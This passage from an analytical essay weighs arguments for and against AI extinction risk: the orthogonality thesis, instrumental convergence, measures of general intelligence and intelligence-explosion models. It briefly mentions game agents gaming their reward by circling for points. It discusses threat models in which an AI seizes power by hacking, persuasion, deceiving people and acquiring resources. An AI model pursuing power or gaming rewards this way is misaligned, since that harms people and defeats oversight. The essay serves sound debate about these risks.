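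Müller and Cannon also list thoughts that a superintelligent Go program would apparently have to be unable to think, such as "Killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal." Häggström answers that being able to consider a sentence is different from concluding that it is true. For example, an intelligent system is less likely than a stupid one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, the sentence about killing humans is false, so a superintelligence would reject it. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the program could agree with the sentence and still not care.

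The reply fails if what Häggström calls the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. This is the view that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them must act on them. The paperclip maximiser would then give up its goal once it became intelligent enough. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but can't rule it out.

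Häggström also admits that his defence is partly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the AI couldn't work out that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips and change its goal. Häggström replied that an AI that did this never had paperclips as its final goal. That answer assumes an AI can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is the point in dispute.

Häggström therefore treats the matter as one of probability. Suppose you think the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. If you give the Tall Order a 30 per cent chance of being true, the risk is

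0.7 × 20 = 14 per cent.

Putting the risk at zero may be too optimistic, because an AI that obeyed the true morality might still get rid of us. Häggström points out that if that morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, the AI would have reason to turn all matter, including us, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon themselves see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it.

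Häggström removes the equivocation by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, and his conclusion follows. But he assumes that the AI has a definite final goal by which it judges everything else. As a commenter on LessWrong objected, this describes only some of the agents people might build.

### Whether reflection would change an AI's goals

Later philosophers have mostly argued about that assumption. Leonard Dung, a philosopher at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, defends Häggström's conclusion most directly in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). He points out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no wish to follow their advice. Dung says Müller and Cannon are probably right that it could reconsider its goals, but that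 it might have no motive to change them.

Dung also thinks that most philosophers who sound sympathetic to the third part of the Tall Order would not grant everything it requires. In a 2020 survey, about 41 per cent of specialists in metaethics, which studies the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. On a strong version of this view, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. A long-standing objection is the amoralist, who understands morality but has no inclination to act on it, and who could even be a professor of ethics. Internalists usually reply that she isn't making genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same about an AI that said killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, and Dung writes that this "is not comforting".

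Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that humans do revise their goals. Dung answers first that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which we don't revise. Hunger strikers make this doubtful, although they still feel hungry. His second, more promising answer is based on reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many AI systems. The system learns to do whatever earns a reward that the developers have specified. They can train a powerful network to maximise almost anything, including points in a video game, and some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned more points than playing properly. If the reward determines a system's goal, the goal doesn't depend on how skilled the system is.

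Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train a system to do a wide range of complex real-world tasks. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong post, gives a reason for doubt. An agent in the video game Minecraft fails to learn if you reward it only for beating the game. According to the post, an agent rewarded for exploring and gathering resources is much more likely to win, although it wasn't trained to want victory. So with a given training method, some goals make an agent more capable than others do. This counts against the independence of goals and ability, but it isn't reassuring, since proponents of the case for AI risk already fear agents that value resources for their own sake.

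*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attacks the orthogonality thesis more broadly. It calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because intelligence evolved together with values, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of organisms, but the objection works only if it also holds for trained machines. Values that help a creature survive can also harm others, as with a wasp that learns where to find caterpillars because its larvae eat them alive.

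Häggström's mechanism also has critics. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler deny that a rational agent has to protect its goals. Instrumental rationality requires you to take suitable means to the ends you have. If a woman training for a marathon stops wanting to run it and skips training the next day, she hasn't neglected the means to her end, because running the marathon is no longer her end. Likewise, an AI that abandoned its goal would not, by doing so, fail to pursue a goal it still had.

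This works well for goals that fade. It is less convincing when an agent deliberately rewrites its goal, because the paperclip maximiser still wants paperclips while it is deciding and can foresee that rewriting will mean fewer of them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask which choices would be rational for an agent with randomly chosen desires, and finds a bias towards keeping those desires. This supports Häggström, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent would keep its goal.

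### From "can" to "will"

Even if the orthogonality thesis is true in the instrumental sense, it means only that an intelligent system could have almost any goal. Bostrom says in a footnote that he means logical possibility, and that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal. The extinction argument depends on the much stronger claim that a superintelligence will probably have a goal nobody intended. A proponent who infers this claim from the thesis without further evidence makes a second mistake, separate from changing the meaning of "intelligence".

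In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges traces this mistake to a habit of counting possible minds. Far more possible minds would be bad for us than good for us, and people infer from this that almost any AI we build will be bad. The same reasoning would show that builders can't build houses, because nearly every way of arranging a pile of bricks is a heap. Developers don't pick minds at random, but train AI on text that people wrote and usually start from systems they have already studied. Gyges accepts the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible and agrees that careless developers could cause a disaster.

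A proponent can answer that bricklayers can see whether a wall is straight, whereas developers can't yet determine a system's goals by examining its internal workings. This is a better argument than counting because it is about what developers can check, and further research could support or undermine it.

### Benthall's instrumental tasks

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall (2015) proposes looking at particular tasks instead of general intelligence. In Bostrom's scenario, an AI improves itself faster and faster until no one can resist it. Benthall observes that the AI needn't surpass us in virtually every domain to do this, only in the ones that help it improve. He suggests taking these instrumental tasks one at a time and asking how hard each is to improve at, a property Bostrom calls recalcitrance.

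Benthall uses prediction as his test case because so many other tasks depend on it. A hacker has to predict how a network will respond, and a manipulator has to predict how people will. He models a predictor as following Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio.

For example, suppose a coin has a 10 per cent chance of being weighted to land heads three times out of four, and is otherwise fair. It lands heads five times in a row, which is about 7.6 times as likely with a weighted coin as with a fair one. The odds that it is weighted rise from 1:9 to about 7.6:9, a probability of about 46 per cent. A superintelligence with the same starting assumptions and the same five tosses would also get 46 per cent, and would have to toss the coin again to do better.

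According to Benthall, there are four ways to predict better:

- **Calculate more accurately.** No system can do better than apply the rule perfectly.
- **Calculate faster.** The system's hardware sets a limit.
- **Start with better assumptions.** A system can't improve these by intelligence alone, because by definition they are whatever it believes before it sees the data.
- **Get better data.** There is no fixed limit, but the system has to interact with the world to collect them.

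He concludes that a system can't improve its predictions much just by rewriting its own code. It would also need faster hardware and better data, which might become steadily harder to find. He therefore thinks regulators who control computing hardware and data storage may matter more to the future of AI than people who design algorithms.

His list is useful, but we can't tell how close anyone is to a limit on improvement just from knowing that the limit exists. Nobody can run a race in zero time, but we can't use that fact to predict how far the world record will fall. Exact Bayesian calculation is impossibly slow for most real problems, so every practical system relies on approximations, and there may be a lot of room to improve them.

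His picture of a system that has to improve alone, on fixed hardware, by editing itself is also out of date. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which the company's Gemini language models propose changes to computer programs and automatic tests select the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the training time by about 1 per cent. It also simplified a circuit for one of Google's forthcoming AI chips. So an AI system can help improve the algorithms and hardware for its successors without doing everything itself. In this case, human engineers chose the problems and Google paid for the chips.

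Whether Benthall's point about data holds now depends on the subject. A program that learns chess by playing against itself produces its own data, and developers train language models on the models' own attempts at mathematical and programming problems, because a computer can check the answers. But an AI testing whether a drug is safe would still have to wait for patients to take it. These examples mean that recalcitrance has to be measured in real research and can't be inferred in advance from Benthall's limits. They don't show that an explosion is coming, since a saving of 1 per cent might be followed by smaller ones.

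### The argument without the word

Stuart Armstrong, a former colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, complained in *General purpose intelligence* that "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better term. Benthall's approach suggests going further and naming the tasks, as Carlsmith did. Bostrom's list of abilities that would help an AI gain power is a reasonable place to start: AI research, strategy, persuasion, hacking, developing technology and making money. The four premises of the extinction argument then become:

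1. Developers will probably build AI that is far more capable than humans at these tasks and can combine them in long plans.
2. Such AI will probably pursue goals that its makers did not intend.
3. Most such goals would give it reason to act against humans.
4. If it acted against humans, its capability at these tasks would be enough for it to win.

Müller and Cannon's objection no longer applies, because the argument no longer uses the word "intelligence". They suspected proponents of assuming, without saying so, the ability to step outside a narrow problem. The first premise now includes that ability explicitly, so a critic can ask for evidence of it.

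The first premise becomes empirical, though skill at hacking will be easier to measure than skill at strategy. Proponents can no longer argue that a machine that excels at mathematics has more intelligence and will therefore excel at persuasion. The change also helps them because, as Dung notes, an AI might overpower humanity by being better at a few strategically important things, without being a superintelligence.

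The orthogonality thesis still holds as a claim about possibility. Nobody has shown that a system must have decent goals to be good at hacking or making money, and many people without decent goals are good at both. So a critic can't dismiss the danger by saying that a truly intelligent machine wouldn't have bad goals. But the thesis doesn't make the second premise probable. How probable that premise is depends on how training shapes a system's goals and whether developers can detect the bad ones.

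The third premise holds in a weaker form, because many goals give an agent some reason to stay switched on and gather resources. But an AI whose only goal is to finish translating a novel by five o'clock would gain little from controlling a power station. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reports that there is still no satisfactory general formal argument that power is useful for almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds that none of the leading informal defences or formal results supports a claim strong enough for the argument about existential risk. These findings don't show that AI systems won't seek power, but a proponent of the argument has to say which goals those systems are likely to have and how far power would help achieve them.

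The fourth premise loses the most support, because the AI's victory no longer follows almost by definition, as it did from Yudkowsky and Soares's account of superintelligence. Proponents therefore need evidence about the AI's starting resources and its opponents' defences.

"Capability" can change meaning too, as "bank" did, if proponents show that AI writes excellent software and then assume it could win a war.

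## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can increase

If a single ability made someone good at both writing software and commanding an army, a machine's success at programming would be evidence that it could win a war. Becker denies that there is such an ability. In the passage that Stephen quotes, Becker accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of assuming that intelligence is "a discrete, measurable concept" and that more resources and processing power will increase it. He objects that Einstein wasn't a great novelist, that the chess champion Bobby Fischer was a paranoid conspiracy theorist, and that no human can hunt by echolocation as well as a bat.

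### The case against a single scale

Becker's examples show that ability is uneven, but uneven abilities can still be combined into a total. A decathlete who sprints well and vaults badly still gets an overall score, though that score depends on the points table. Under the tables in force in 1984, Daley Thompson's Olympic decathlon and Jürgen Hingsen's best were worth 8,798 points each. Under the tables that replaced them, the same performances were worth 8,847 and 8,832, and Thompson held the world record alone.

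Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no single correct way to score intelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as success at achieving goals in environments, and a system can do well with some goals and environments and badly with others. Producing a single number requires sorting these goals and environments into types and deciding how much each type counts. A system that scores 3.56 under one plausible model will score very differently under another that is about as plausible.

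They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman skill with mistakes few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. Such a mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks broad ability, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that a system has broad ability either. They think AI with uneven abilities is much more likely than a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything.

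In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, deny that even humans have general intelligence. They argue that evolution equipped us for the tasks that mattered to our survival, and that we overlook the tasks it didn't equip us for. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computers play far better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

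They are right that humans can solve only a sliver of all possible problems, but most possible problems are of no use to anyone. Being unable to memorise a random table that pairs every thousand-digit number with another, for example, wouldn't cause anyone to lose a war. They propose that AI research aim for a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that we can't. This is hardly reassuring, since most proponents of the extinction argument would accept it as a description of superintelligence. Their recommendation to build separate specialists, such as one AI for folding proteins and another for folding laundry, is a more important disagreement with those proponents, because it may be harder for a collection of specialists to act on a single plan.

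### What psychologists can measure

Psychologists disagree about what intelligence is. They had been giving intelligence tests for eighty years by 1986, but when Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts that year to define intelligence, nearly every one gave a different answer.

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He attributed this to a general intelligence, which he called g. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reviews the evidence since then. To extract the g factor, a psychologist gives many people a set of tests and calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. She then looks for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as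 much as possible of the difference between people. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share it captures is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, their first principal component, a common estimate of the g factor, accounts for 46 per cent of the variance in scores. In real sets of tests, the figure is typically 40 to 60 per cent. The g factor strongly predicts education, performance at work and health, and g factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95. Researchers have also found a similar factor in mice.

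So there is good evidence that people's abilities are correlated to some extent. Fischer is no counterexample, because many people can be exceptional at one thing and below average at another even if there is a general factor. Suppose that two abilities correlate at 0.5 and that scores on both are normally distributed. Among people who score two standard deviations above average on one ability (higher than about 98 per cent of the population), roughly one in eight will be below average on the other.

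The general factor of intelligence, g, describes differences between people, and it wouldn't exist if everyone had the same abilities, however clever they all were. IQ scores also compare people, with the average set at 100 and each standard deviation at 15 points. A machine with an IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the human average, and no human population is large enough to give that number a meaning.

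Nor do the correlations explain themselves. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern, which nearly everyone accepts, from the claim that something in the mind causes it. Psychologists have proposed several explanations:

- **A common cause.** Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and Arthur Jensen thought of it as the speed or efficiency of the nervous system.
- **Overlapping samples.** Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that every test draws on many small elements of the mind. If there are 100 unrelated elements and each test uses 50 of them at random, two tests will share about 25, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5 without any general ability.
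- **Mutual reinforcement.** Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities help each other to develop. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading enlarges her vocabulary.
- **Overlapping processes.** Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016 that many tests depend on the same few processes, such as keeping one's attention on a problem, so that a weakness in one of them lowers many scores.

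All four theories predict positive correlations, so we can't use the correlations to decide which is right. The theories differ on what would happen if somebody improved a mind. If abilities share a common cause, improving that cause would raise every ability. On Thomson's theory, improving one element would help only the tasks that use it.

Brain research hasn't settled whether intelligence is one quantity. In 2007 Rex Jung and Richard Haier linked g to a network that joins the frontal and parietal lobes, and a 2010 study of 241 patients with brain damage found that injuries to parts of such a network lowered g. A large review from 2015 found that brain size correlates with test scores at only about 0.24, so it accounts for about 6 per cent of the differences in scores. Neuroscientists can use these findings to decide where to look, but they have no agreed account of how the network solves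 a problem.

Scientists largely agree that the correlations exist, despite a few famous dissenters, but Becker is right that they have reached no consensus about what g is. The mechanism is also unknown, as Stephen says, but psychologists predict school results without knowing it, so people can judge ability without it. However, g also does little to support the case for AI risk, because the data come almost entirely from humans and can't show that whatever g measures could rise far above the human range.

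### Common factors in AI scores

Researchers have applied the same method to language models, using benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in place of mental tests. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that one factor accounted for 66 per cent of the differences between models, compared with the 40 to 50 per cent they give for humans. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer gets 90 per cent, though from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

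Others have found more than one factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models in which Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* treats such conflicting results as a sign that the method's preconditions don't hold for AI. One precondition is that the tests cover nearly all the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set of tests for humans, and machines may need a different set.

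The factor might also be strong for more ordinary reasons. Ilić and Gignac suspected that their benchmarks were too similar, and since none of them tested spatial ability, they declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates the correlations. When Krakauer removed the improvement over time from his data, the share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so release dates explain some of the pattern but not most of it. Developers also train their models on much of the same internet text, and removing the improvement over time doesn't correct for that.

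Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the differences among models released in the year to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released since September 2024. The second figure comes from just four models, and he warns that this sample is too small to confirm the change.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the progress of AI, uses the general factor to put models on one scale. According to Epoch AI, its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, and a model gets a higher value for doing better on harder ones. Few models have taken every test, so Epoch relies on overlaps, much as a coach can compare two runners who have never met if both have raced against a third. The underlying model is roughly

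expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half the answers right. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points better should get 73 per cent, and one 20 points better should get 88 per cent.

On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a value of about 126. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Epoch chose the index's zero and the size of a point by assigning round numbers to two models, as Anders Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Astra's value is 11 per cent higher than GPT-5's, but that doesn't mean Astra is 11 per cent more capable. Epoch calls a value on the index "an abstract number".

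A textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab explains that numbers measure something only to the extent that the relations between them match relations we can observe among the things themselves. The order of the models on Epoch AI's index passes this test fairly well, but the distances between them depend on the formula. The index has recently been rising by about 14 points a year, which looks like a straight line on a graph. If Epoch replaced each value x with 2^(x/14) and adjusted its formula to match, the models would keep the same order and the same expected scores, but the new index would double every year. Nobody can tell from the graph alone whether intelligence is growing steadily or exploding. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method as "just an early attempt".

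### Why scores can rise together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies success at unrelated tasks, so a developer who increases it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities. Developers have to work on each one, and they do so because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in either world.

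If some parents at a school pay for tutors in every subject, their children will do well in both French and chemistry, and the marks will correlate even if studying French does nothing for anyone's chemistry. To find out whether it does, the school would have to give some pupils extra French lessons and see whether their chemistry improved. Likewise, the best test for AI is to train a model on one kind of task and see what else it gets better at.

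Epoch found a hint that the world is partly contingent. The general factor captured about half the variation in this data set. Models scored high on the next largest component if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on programming and similar work. But this component was barely distinguishable from chance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. That small gap is consistent with a deep world, but also with one in which companies pay to improve everything at once.

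Even in a contingent world, proponents could expect a machine to be good at both mathematics and persuasion if companies kept paying for both. Epoch's author doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many tasks developers can train a model on, but thinks that in such a world they would have to pay for each gain.

### Giving machines human tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets out the test that Bender criticised, which compares machines directly with people. The paper bases the tasks on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, and a system gets full marks only if its range and skill at least match those of an educated adult. The theory has g at the top, 16 broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). The test leaves out the physical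 and sensory abilities and covers ten areas, each worth 10 per cent of the total.

GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing new long-term memories. It did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten areas, so no weighting would put it behind. But its distance from an educated adult depends on how the scores are combined. If memory storage counted for half of the total and the other nine areas shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall to about 32 per cent. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so the zero for memory storage would reduce GPT-5's total to zero.

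*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average can make a system look broadly competent when it has a catastrophic weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues concede this, saying that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the scores for every area and accept that other weights would be reasonable.

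The tests also may not measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. Repeating a long list of digits strains a person's memory but may not strain a computer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls this an open question that research on humans can't answer. Scores also can't go above full marks, so the tests can't show how far a machine exceeds humans in any area. They may help detect AGI, but they don't measure how far AGI is from superintelligence.

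### Danger without a ranking

Hendrycks and his co-authors tie danger to particular abilities rather than to the total score. They list kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic, one that can attack a country's energy grid, and one that can operate indefinitely while acquiring resources and defending itself.

The futurist David Wood had already made the general point against Becker, whose book *More Everything Forever* argues that the idea of superintelligence wrongly reduces intelligence to a single parameter, g. In *The most dangerous book about AI ever written* (2025), Wood imagines chimpanzees reassuring each other that no single parameter makes humans superior, since chimpanzees are better at various things. They would be right, but humans would still decide how much forest to leave them. The comparison shows that one species can dominate another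 without outranking it on every ability, but it doesn't establish that AI will dominate us as we dominate chimpanzees.

Suppose that a machine and a team of human experts attempt five tasks and get these invented marks out of 100:

| Task | Machine | Human team |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computer networks | 95 | 60 |
| Persuading strangers | 80 | 70 |
| Planning a long campaign | 75 | 65 |
| Judging a novel | 30 | 90 |
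| Folding laundry | 10 | 95 |

If all five tasks count equally, the humans win 76 to 58. If the first three count for 30 per cent each and the last two for 5 per cent each, the machine wins 77 to about 68. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would say that neither set of weights is correct, so the question of which is more intelligent has no answer. But the machine leads on all three tasks that would help it seize power, so anyone who cares only about those tasks will rank it ahead, whatever weights they use.

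Critics can fairly dispute which tasks belong on the short list. Even folding laundry may be relevant, because it requires dexterity, and so does repairing a power station. A machine that took control of a country but couldn't replace a blown transformer would soon lose electricity. It might get around this by paying or deceiving people to do the repairs, using persuasion to make up for its lack of dexterity, or by waiting until factories had produced enough capable robots. A proponent has to explain which of these it would do.

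Opponents can also exploit a gap. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally beats professionals. He used a tactic that another program had discovered by playing KataGo repeatedly. If powerful AI is as strange as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect, it may have similar weaknesses, which counts against the premise that it would win. But people would have to find the weaknesses first, and a hostile AI might not let them test it thousands of times.

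The danger from an AI is also easier to miss when its mix of abilities is strange. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman could be caught off guard. An AI might surpass us at the tasks that matter while still failing at tasks any child can do.

### What an intelligence explosion needs

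One route to superintelligence does depend on something that grows. In a 1965 passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

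Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially if intelligences can't be ranked from lower to higher. But a ranking alone doesn't establish exponential growth, because the same sequence of improving models can look like steady growth or an explosion depending on the units, as the rescaled Epoch index shows.

The philosopher David Chalmers showed in *The Singularity* (2010) that the argument can do without general intelligence. He asks for three things:

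1. There is some capacity, G, such that a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at building systems that have G.
2. We can build a system with more G than we have.
3. Some other ability that we care about, H, increases as G does.

If nothing intervenes, G will keep growing from one generation of machines to the next, and H will grow with it. G could be skill at AI research, and H skill at hacking. Neither has to be the general intelligence Spearman was looking for. G still needs a unit, because "proportionately" means nothing without one, but AI research offers some natural units, such as the hours it takes to complete a given project.

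The third condition looks doubtful in a contingent world, where getting better at one task doesn't improve performance on others. But AI research is an unusual skill because its purpose is to give machines other skills. A machine that was good at it could produce training data for hacking and then for persuasion, as human developers do now. This would be harder for skills that require slow experiments in the physical world.

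David Thorstad, another philosopher, questions whether the growth would continue. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find, citing the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research also has bottlenecks. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only ten times faster. Chips can't shrink forever, and they need energy. Exponential increases in computing power have also produced only steady gains in some tasks, such as chess.

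His first objection would have to establish how quickly the work needed to double AI's ability grows with each doubling. Suppose AI does all the research, each doubling of its ability doubles the speed of the work, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling requires one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7, so progress accelerates. If each requires three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down. If each requires exactly twice as much work, every doubling takes 12 months, and this is the threshold between the two cases.

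Bloom and his colleagues compare the early 1970s with a later period, by which time chip density had doubled about 20 times and the number of researchers had grown 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took only about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before, which is far below the turning point. But the figure doesn't show that an explosion would happen either, because doubling the density of a chip doesn't double the ability of the people who design the next one. To find out, someone would have to measure how much faster AI research goes when the AI doing it improves.

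Thorstad's point about chess also depends on the units. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a program that gains points at a steady rate improves its odds exponentially. A critic can therefore call the progress slow while a proponent calls it an explosion, based on the same games. His points about bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer, because experiments take time and factories take years to build regardless of how intelligence is measured.

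The extinction argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. If developers kept improving AI one skill at a time, with human researchers and ordinary investment, they might still end up with a machine that was best at every task relevant to seizing power. People would have more time to notice its abilities and prepare, and a proponent of the argument would have to explain why they hadn't used that time.

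## Whether something can be predicted without a theory of it

How much time people would have to prepare depends on when such a machine arrives, if it ever does, and some critics deny that anybody can know this. In September 2026, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in response to Anthropic employees who had said publicly that the AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. "We have no idea how to create such machines," he wrote, adding that we don't know whether they are possible and that, if they are, we are "many, many key technical innovations away".

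In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, accepts that there are consistent philosophical arguments that AGI is possible, but finds "no good argument for when it might be built". He thinks that giving a range of dates with probabilities doesn't help, because the forecaster still needs reasons for those probabilities. In a passage about plans to enhance human intelligence, he writes more broadly that there is "no firm ground for any prediction" of how long any technological breakthrough will take.

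Building a superintelligence, forecasting its arrival and forecasting its behaviour are different tasks, and one may be possible without a theory of intelligence even if another isn't. A dog breeder who has never heard of genes can produce a fiercer dog and predict how it will react to a burglar, even though she can't predict which litter it will come from.

### Building without a theory

Engineers built steam engines long before anyone understood how heat becomes work. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712, and James Watt patented his improvement in 1769. Sadi Carnot didn't publish his analysis of the limits of such engines until 1824, and even he wrongly thought that heat was a weightless fluid. Physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Newcomen's engine did rely on a recent scientific discovery, the pressure of the air, which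 pushed its piston into the vacuum left by condensing steam, but he didn't need a theory of heat to build it.

Carnot's work showed how much better the engines could get. In its modern form, his result is that an engine taking in heat at absolute temperature T₁ and giving it off at T₂ can turn at most

1 − T₂/T₁

of that heat into work. With steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 20 °C (293 K), the limit is about 21 per cent. Newcomen's engines managed less than 1 per cent, but he couldn't have known how much room for improvement he had. AI developers are in his position, because nobody has an agreed theory of how far their methods can go.

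Thermometers also came before the theory of heat. Daniel Fahrenheit was making reliable ones by 1714. Around 1760, Joseph Black used thermometers to show that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting any warmer, so heat and temperature are different things. People had been reading thermometers for decades without knowing exactly what they measured, and the same could happen to people who measure AI before they can explain it.

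The atomic bomb, by contrast, depended on theory from the start. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Soon afterwards, Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, in which each nuclear reaction releases particles that set off more. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in 1938, and in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only about a pound of one rare form of it. Their estimate was too low by a factor of nearly a hundred, but their memorandum helped persuade the British government to start a bomb project. Nobody would have spent years separating that form of uranium without a theory that predicted a bomb could work. By 1945 the physicists trusted their theory enough to use the uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full test.

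One reason for the difference is that a bad steam engine still works. Newcomen's engine wasted nearly all the energy in its coal, but it drained the mine, so owners bought it and mechanics improved it. Too little uranium produces no explosion at all, so people tinkering with small lumps of it wouldn't have known whether they were getting closer to a bomb. Language models are more like steam engines, because even weak ones are useful enough to sell, and developers can tell from test scores whether a change has helped. But this doesn't show that the same tinkering will lead to superintelligence, since no amount of work on Watt's engine would have produced a nuclear reactor.

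Newport is right that nobody has a plan for building a superintelligence, but that doesn't show that nobody will build one. His claim that superintelligence is many innovations away is also a forecast, and we can't count the remaining innovations if we have no idea how to build it.

He made his case with an analogy in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, written shortly after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. In it, a scientist lectures a bioethics conference on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience interrupts to ask why anyone expects to clone one, and laughs when the scientist answers that genetics is moving fast. This is a fair criticism of anyone who moves from "if we get superintelligence" to "when we get it" without giving a reason. But a biologist in the audience could name the obstacle to cloning a Tyrannosaurus, which is that DNA decays. The oldest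 DNA recovered so far is about two million years old, and the last Tyrannosaurus died 66 million years ago. Nobody has identified an obstacle like that for superintelligence, and critics who tried to prove one exists haven't succeeded.

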